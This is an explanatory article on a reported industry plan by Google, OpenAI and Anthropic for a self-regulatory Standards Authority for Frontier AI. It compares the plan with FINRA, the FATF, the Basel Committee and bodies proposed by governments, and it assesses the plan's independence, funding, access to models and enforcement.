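Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to found a body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to write common safety and security standards for frontier developers. Other countries could adopt its standards, but the founders could not make anyone comply without help from governments, and they now plan to start without government oversight. They modeled the idea on FINRA, the private regulator of American brokers, but their plan so far lacks most of what gives FINRA its power.

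### What is confirmed and what is only reported

On 15 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, and said the idea came from Hassabis's July proposal, according to eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026). Three days earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had asked frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards. The three companies were already talking by then, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*.

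Most of the detail comes from people who spoke anonymously. On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, added that nobody had set out the authority's enforcement powers. A longer Chinese account of the same report, by 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, lists four planned functions:

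- supporting outside tests of models before release;
- writing rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- turning the companies' earlier voluntary commitments into working standards;
- setting qualifications for independent auditors.

The companies promised to protect model weights but never specified which attackers their defences should stop. The third function could repeat this weakness if the standard copied those promises. But three developers that know their own defences could also agree on a level of protection, which governments have so far failed to do.

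The working group had not decided whether the authority would test models itself. The Commerce Department's CAISI already does some of this testing, but some members of the group doubted that it had the resources to keep up. The authority would set the benchmarks used to decide which models need evaluation. 李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to be in the first round, though they could be included later if they developed a sufficiently capable model. The group had not settled how companies would become members.

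The people discussed for the top posts came from both American parties. They included Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI until June 2026; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice; and the investor David Friedberg. The companies have reportedly approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive, but nobody had yet contacted some of the others, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026).

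The possible scientific advisers are Beth Barnes, who runs the testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. Both know the subject very well but would bring conflicts of interest. Amodei gives METR as an example of an evaluator that could work inside AI companies. The authority would decide which auditors are qualified, so Barnes would have to stay out of any decision that affected METR.

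Self-regulation was partly the government's choice. The companies had first wanted a body with federal oversight. The White House drafted an order to create one, but it did not win enough support inside the administration. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had publicly opposed new controls. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further, according to 李.

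On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed a separate voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves". The White House was considering making the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. If the accord became binding, companies would need outside auditors, and hiring one from the authority's list of qualified auditors could become a condition of doing business in the United States.

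The latest detailed reports on the authority, from late September, describe a body with no confirmed chief executive, charter or list of members. As of early December, it is therefore uncertain whether the founders will meet their target date.

### How FINRA works

In 1938, Congress passed a law that let brokers form associations to police themselves under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets. That law is the legal basis for the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which took its present form in 2007 and oversees more than 3,000 firms.

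Membership is compulsory in practice, because federal law bars almost any broker that deals with the public from operating outside such an association, and FINRA is the only general one. Members pay fees based on their revenue, staff and trading. They must also hand over documents and testify when FINRA investigates. A firm that refuses can lose its membership and therefore its right to do business.

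FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a member. In 2021 it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million in fines and compensation, partly for giving customers misleading information. A firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

The SEC also has to approve most of FINRA's rules, usually after public comment, and it inspects FINRA itself. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a broker, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court reasoned that a private body probably cannot use that much government power without supervision.

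| | FINRA | Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Membership | Compulsory for almost all brokers that serve the public | Rules undecided; no law obliges anyone to join |
| Money | Fees that members must pay | No published plan; Hassabis expected most of it to come from industry |
| Board | Public governors outnumber industry ones | No published rules |
| Access | Members must answer requests for information | Undecided, including whether it would test models |
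| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | None set out |
| Government oversight | SEC approves rules and hears appeals | None planned |

Like FINRA, the planned authority would be founded by industry and probably funded by its members, but it would have far fewer of them. FINRA loses little income when it expels a broker. If three companies paid equal shares of the new authority's budget, expelling one would cost it a third of its income, and the expelled company could still sell its models.

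Critics say FINRA is too gentle with large firms, even with compulsory membership and federal oversight. A body with neither would find it harder to discipline its founders.

Nuclear power may be a closer precedent for a body that begins without legal powers. In 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators founded an institute to inspect each other's plants. In 1989, after Chernobyl, operators from both sides of the Cold War founded a world association that still sends teams to review members' plants. Each operator had reason to fear that another operator's accident would close its own reactors. Altman made a similar point about AI in September, saying that people get very scared at any suggestion that some companies might "not do the right thing".

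The nuclear bodies show that companies can run an inspection scheme across borders. But these bodies keep most of their findings confidential, and they work alongside government regulators that license reactors and can shut them down. An AI developer that ignored the authority's advice would face no comparable regulator in the United States.

### Five problems with the design

In July 2026, while the White House was still considering a FINRA-style body, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, set out five questions that the body's founders would have to answer. Nguyen was previously chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Tabassi advised the US standards institute NIST on AI. The three thought the FINRA form could be reasonable if the details were right.

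**Independence.** Companies that fund their own evaluators have a conflict of interest, which Nguyen and colleagues compare to the one at credit-rating agencies. Investors rely on a bond's safety rating, but the company or bank that issues the bond usually chooses and pays the agency that rates it, so a strict agency may lose customers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies gave top ratings to mortgage investments that later collapsed.

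The comparison with credit rating agencies fits the auditors better than the standards authority. An issuer can take its business to another agency, and a developer could likewise choose among the auditors that the authority had approved. But it could not switch authorities if there were only one. After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Senate voted to have a public board assign agencies to certain issuers, but the final law only ordered a study, and regulators never adopted the scheme. Anthropic's idea of assigning evaluators at random might meet similar resistance.

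FINRA addresses this problem by giving public governors a majority on its board. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because public members can develop conflicts of interest and gradually lose sight of the public's priorities.

Unlike a brokerage inspection, a test that shows how a model breaks into power grids may produce secrets that a foreign army would want. A body with early access to every leading developer's models would also be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, so it would need excellent AI security in the narrow sense before it could test anyone else's. If intelligence agencies took control of the body to protect its secrets, it would no longer be independent or public. If it did not test for dangerous capabilities at all, the US government might first learn of them from an adversary.

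Nguyen and colleagues propose deciding in advance who sees what. The public would get ratings, the developer would get confidential findings, and only people with security clearances would see details of dangerous capabilities. A small cleared group in the intelligence community could tell the testers about real threats without writing the tests itself.

**Legitimacy.** The EU, the UK, South Korea and Japan would hesitate to let an American body funded by American companies judge international standards. The public might also distrust tests that cover only what companies and security agencies fear, and leave out jobs, privacy and inequality. The suggested remedy is to reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups from the start, and to protect funding to assess effects on people's rights.

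Outside evaluators now work under confidentiality agreements, one release at a time, and only if the developer agrees. Nguyen and colleagues want companies to commit money and access together for several years, including access to models used only inside the company, so that developers can't quietly withdraw either after a bad result. They also want evaluation to become a career with stable jobs and rules on conflicts of interest. Evaluators who hope to work for a developer may be reluctant to offend it.

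Amodei has since committed Anthropic to hosting "embedded evaluators", outsiders who have much the same access as employees and can examine how a model is trained as well as the finished product. He made the commitment in September, and by November the company had begun working with some, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026). This goes well beyond the Paris Call's conditional wording on outside evaluation. But one company's voluntary arrangement does not give the planned authority access to any other company.

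Nobody has a settled method for deciding whether a frontier model is safe. Benchmarks stop distinguishing between models once they all score near the top, testers often fail to report how uncertain their results are, and a certificate can go out of date when the developer changes the model. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore certify a company's procedures and continuous monitoring rather than a model at a single point in time. This would work quite well for protection against theft, because a data centre changes more slowly than the models in it. It is riskier as a safeguard against misuse, since a company can follow all its procedures and still release a dangerous model.

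### Who should pay for writing the standards

Nguyen and colleagues' main proposal is to separate three kinds of work and pay for them differently:

1. **Specifications.** The documents that define "safe" and "tested" would use only neutral money from outside the industry.
2. **Infrastructure.** AI companies would pay for shared testing tools through an engineering organisation such as MLCommons, which maintains AI benchmarks. Every evaluator could use the tools, so results would be easier to compare.
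3. **Evaluation.** Public-interest institutions would run the tests. RAND, which can do classified work, might work with a group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology, which knows civil rights.

A government or a foundation could probably afford the first kind of work, writing specifications, because it mostly takes people and time. The second and third kinds need the computing power that drives up the cost. Hassabis's practical argument for industry money, that skilled staff and large-scale testing are expensive, is therefore weaker for specifications. However, a foundation whose wealth consists of shares in an AI developer would not count as neutral.

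Independent funding alone would not remove the companies' influence. AI developers can influence an ISO standard without funding ISO, because they supply the experts and often the first draft. The drafting group would also need members without ties to the companies, and a public record of who proposed each clause.

The proposal also does not specify who would pay for the tests. If the developers would again be the ones paying, the common fund that Anthropic suggested would help.

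As reported, the authority would do the reverse of what Nguyen and colleagues recommend. The companies founding it would write the specifications, set the qualifications for auditors and perhaps run some tests. Nguyen and colleagues think industry could fund and staff most of what is missing, but could not be a neutral convener for itself. They want a small coalition of research, civil-society and measurement organisations to draft the design with companies and the government.

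### The case against the founders

Aidan Gomez of Cohere has accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules but objects to who writes them and whose interests they protect. His objection is unsurprising because Cohere competes with all three founders, but the reported exclusion of other companies from the early planning gives him a good argument. Meta's expected absence from the first evaluations weakens the charge somewhat, because it suggests the founders would begin by placing burdens on themselves.

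Senator Bernie Sanders distrusts the companies' promises altogether and has called for "binding international safety rules, not voluntary standards from the industry". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the leading company decide how fast all of them develop AI. According to 李, someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum complained that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding another organisation.

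That last criticism is partly justified because the Frontier Model Forum already lists identifying best practices and supporting standards as one of its three tasks. The new authority would largely duplicate the Forum if it only published recommendations, but it would add something if it could test models, approve auditors or punish a member.

The best argument for the founders is that they can act sooner than government. Congress has passed no law on frontier testing, the White House has asked the industry to go first, and models improve every few months. Three companies can agree on an incident form by January. The founders may also want a government to take over later. In his November essay, Amodei outlined a law with requirements on testing, auditing and embedded evaluators, which would provide some of the legal force that the authority lacks.

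### Accept the offer, but make it enforceable

Two weeks after the Evian summit, Brookings advised the G7 to accept the companies' proposal for common standards, but to include governments and civil society and make the standards enforceable. It warned that purely technical standards would solve the companies' problem of conflicting national rules while letting governments appear to be acting. It also wanted standards for how companies behave in the market, with audits to check compliance. Google and Meta donate to Brookings, which says donations do not influence its authors.

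It cited two precedents from finance: the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which writes rules on money laundering, and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes rules on the safety of banks. Brookings argued that their standards were not voluntary in practice. That is largely right, but neither body works the way a company-founded authority would.

**The Financial Action Task Force.** The G7 founded the FATF in 1989. It has no treaty and cannot fine anyone. It secures compliance through pressure on countries:

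1. Member governments agree on a set of recommendations, for example that banks must check who their customers are.
2. Each country writes them into its own law and enforces them against its own banks.
3. Experts from other countries visit, check the law and how well it works, and publish grades.
4. A country with serious weaknesses goes on a public "grey list" and agrees to a plan for fixing them.
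5. The worst cases, such as North Korea, go on a blacklist. Members then tell their banks to apply extra checks or to limit business there.

The lists work because foreign banks become more cautious about a listed country, which makes it harder for that country to trade and borrow. Pakistan was on the grey list from 2018 to 2022 and had to complete 34 measures to get off it.

Pressure works less well on the most powerful member. In 2016 the FATF gave the United States its lowest grade for rules on disclosing who really owns a company. Congress passed a disclosure law four years later, but in 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it. An AI body that relied on lists would have even more difficulty with the United States, because most frontier developers are American. Other countries could threaten to keep unsafe models out of their markets, but carrying out the threat would deprive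 their own companies of products they use.

The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a group of large industrial economies, founded the Basel Committee in 1974, after the failure of the German bank Herstatt disrupted foreign-exchange markets. Brookings wrote that G7 leaders created the committee after the 2008 financial crisis, but it already existed and responded to the crisis with Basel III, revised rules on how much capital banks must hold to absorb losses.

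The correction matters because the Basel Committee did not issue its first common capital standard until 1988, 14 years after it was founded. The FATF wrote its recommendations more quickly, but did not publish its first blacklist until 2000. Neither history gives the G7 reason to expect a new AI body to have the Basel Committee's authority within a year or two.

The committee's decisions have no legal force. Members are expected to put them into national law, and national supervisors then enforce them. A supervisor can examine a bank's books, order it to raise more money or stop it from paying dividends. Committee members also review each other's rules and publish grades. In 2014 they found the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades. Even so, both the EU and the United States missed the agreed date of January 2023 for the last part of Basel III.

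Banks lobby the Basel Committee and the FATF hard, but they are not members of either. Public officials write the standards, and a public authority with power over each firm enforces them. These precedents therefore support Brookings' demand for enforcement much better than they support a body founded by the firms. To follow them, most G7 members would first have to create an agency with the powers over frontier developers that a bank supervisor has over banks.

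### What governments have proposed instead

On 22 September 2026, a week after OpenAI confirmed its plan, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission called for tighter control of frontier AI. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Norway, Finland, the Netherlands, Spain, Australia and Singapore (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). They wanted mandatory testing before release and assessment by outside experts with enough access to judge the risks. They also asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and bring governments together when AI passed agreed levels of capability.

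This statement is much closer to what Sanders wants than to what the companies plan, but it does not create the body or oblige any signatory to pass a law. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign it. Seven weeks later, Britain, France and Japan signed the Paris Call, which asks less of developers. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has said he wants to broker a global AI agreement when his country chairs the G20.

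Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said on the same day that he had discussed a second idea with his G7 counterparts, a "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before release, BNN Bloomberg reported. Prime Minister Carney had suggested something like the Financial Stability Board, which he chaired for seven years. The G20 set up that board in 2009 to watch for risks to the world's financial system.

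The board's name suggests a different job from the one Solomon described, because the Financial Stability Board coordinates finance ministries, central banks and standards bodies and does not inspect individual banks. Testing unreleased models would require laboratories, secure computers and an agreement with every developer. A board that only coordinated would be far easier to create and would resemble the high-level group that G7 ministers left as an option in October.

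The third alternative already exists. In November 2024 the European Commission and nine governments, including those of the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and Singapore, linked their testing institutes through what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members run the same tests on the same model and compare results, which shows where differences in method or language change the outcome. Their first exercise used a Meta model whose weights anyone could download, so they did not need a developer to grant access. The network cannot secure that access itself, because each institute depends on its own government's agreements with developers.

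### How the options compare

| | Expertise | Independence from developers | Access to models | Enforcement | Acceptance outside the US |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as reported | Strong | Weak | Good for founders' models, if they allow it | None set out | Weak |
| FINRA-style body under a federal regulator | Strong, if it pays well | Moderate; depends on board and funding | Strong, if a law requires it | Strong in the US | Weak without foreign seats |
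| New body on the lines of the 21-country statement | Would have to be built | Strong | Uncertain without US cooperation | Possible in members' own markets | Strong among signatories |
| Canadian technology stability board | Would have to be built | Probably strong | Uncertain | None described | Good in the G7, less certain elsewhere |
| Network of government testing institutes | Good but uneven | Strong | Depends on national agreements | None | Fairly strong |

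The companies clearly have the most expertise, but that is not a reason to give them the final decision. Their engineers can explain to a public body how an attack works and build the tools for testing it without voting on what counts as a pass.

The planned authority scores worst on independence, but its founders could easily fix some of the problems before launch. They could give a majority of board seats to people who have never worked for a member, publish drafts for comment, and let an outside body choose the auditors. Financial independence would take longer because nobody has yet offered independent funding.

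Access and enforcement both depend on national law. An American statute could require a developer to open its models to evaluators and obey the result, whether the evaluator was CAISI or a private authority under CAISI's supervision. Other governments have less power over the developers, but the EU can already fine a developer that breaks the AI Act, and the 21 signatories could make a test result a condition of selling a model in their countries. A developer might respond by launching there later, as American technology companies have sometimes done in Europe, so the condition would work best if many countries imposed it together.

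Whether other countries accept the authority's standards depends a good deal on who can vote on them. Under the WTO's test, a document from a closed group of companies is not an international standard, regardless of its quality. The authority could address this by sending its finished texts to ISO or ETSI, where national bodies from other countries would decide whether to adopt them. It could also ask the network of testing institutes to try out its tests before anyone relied on them. If a Japanese or Kenyan institute ran the same test on the same model and got a different result, the founders would have to explain why.
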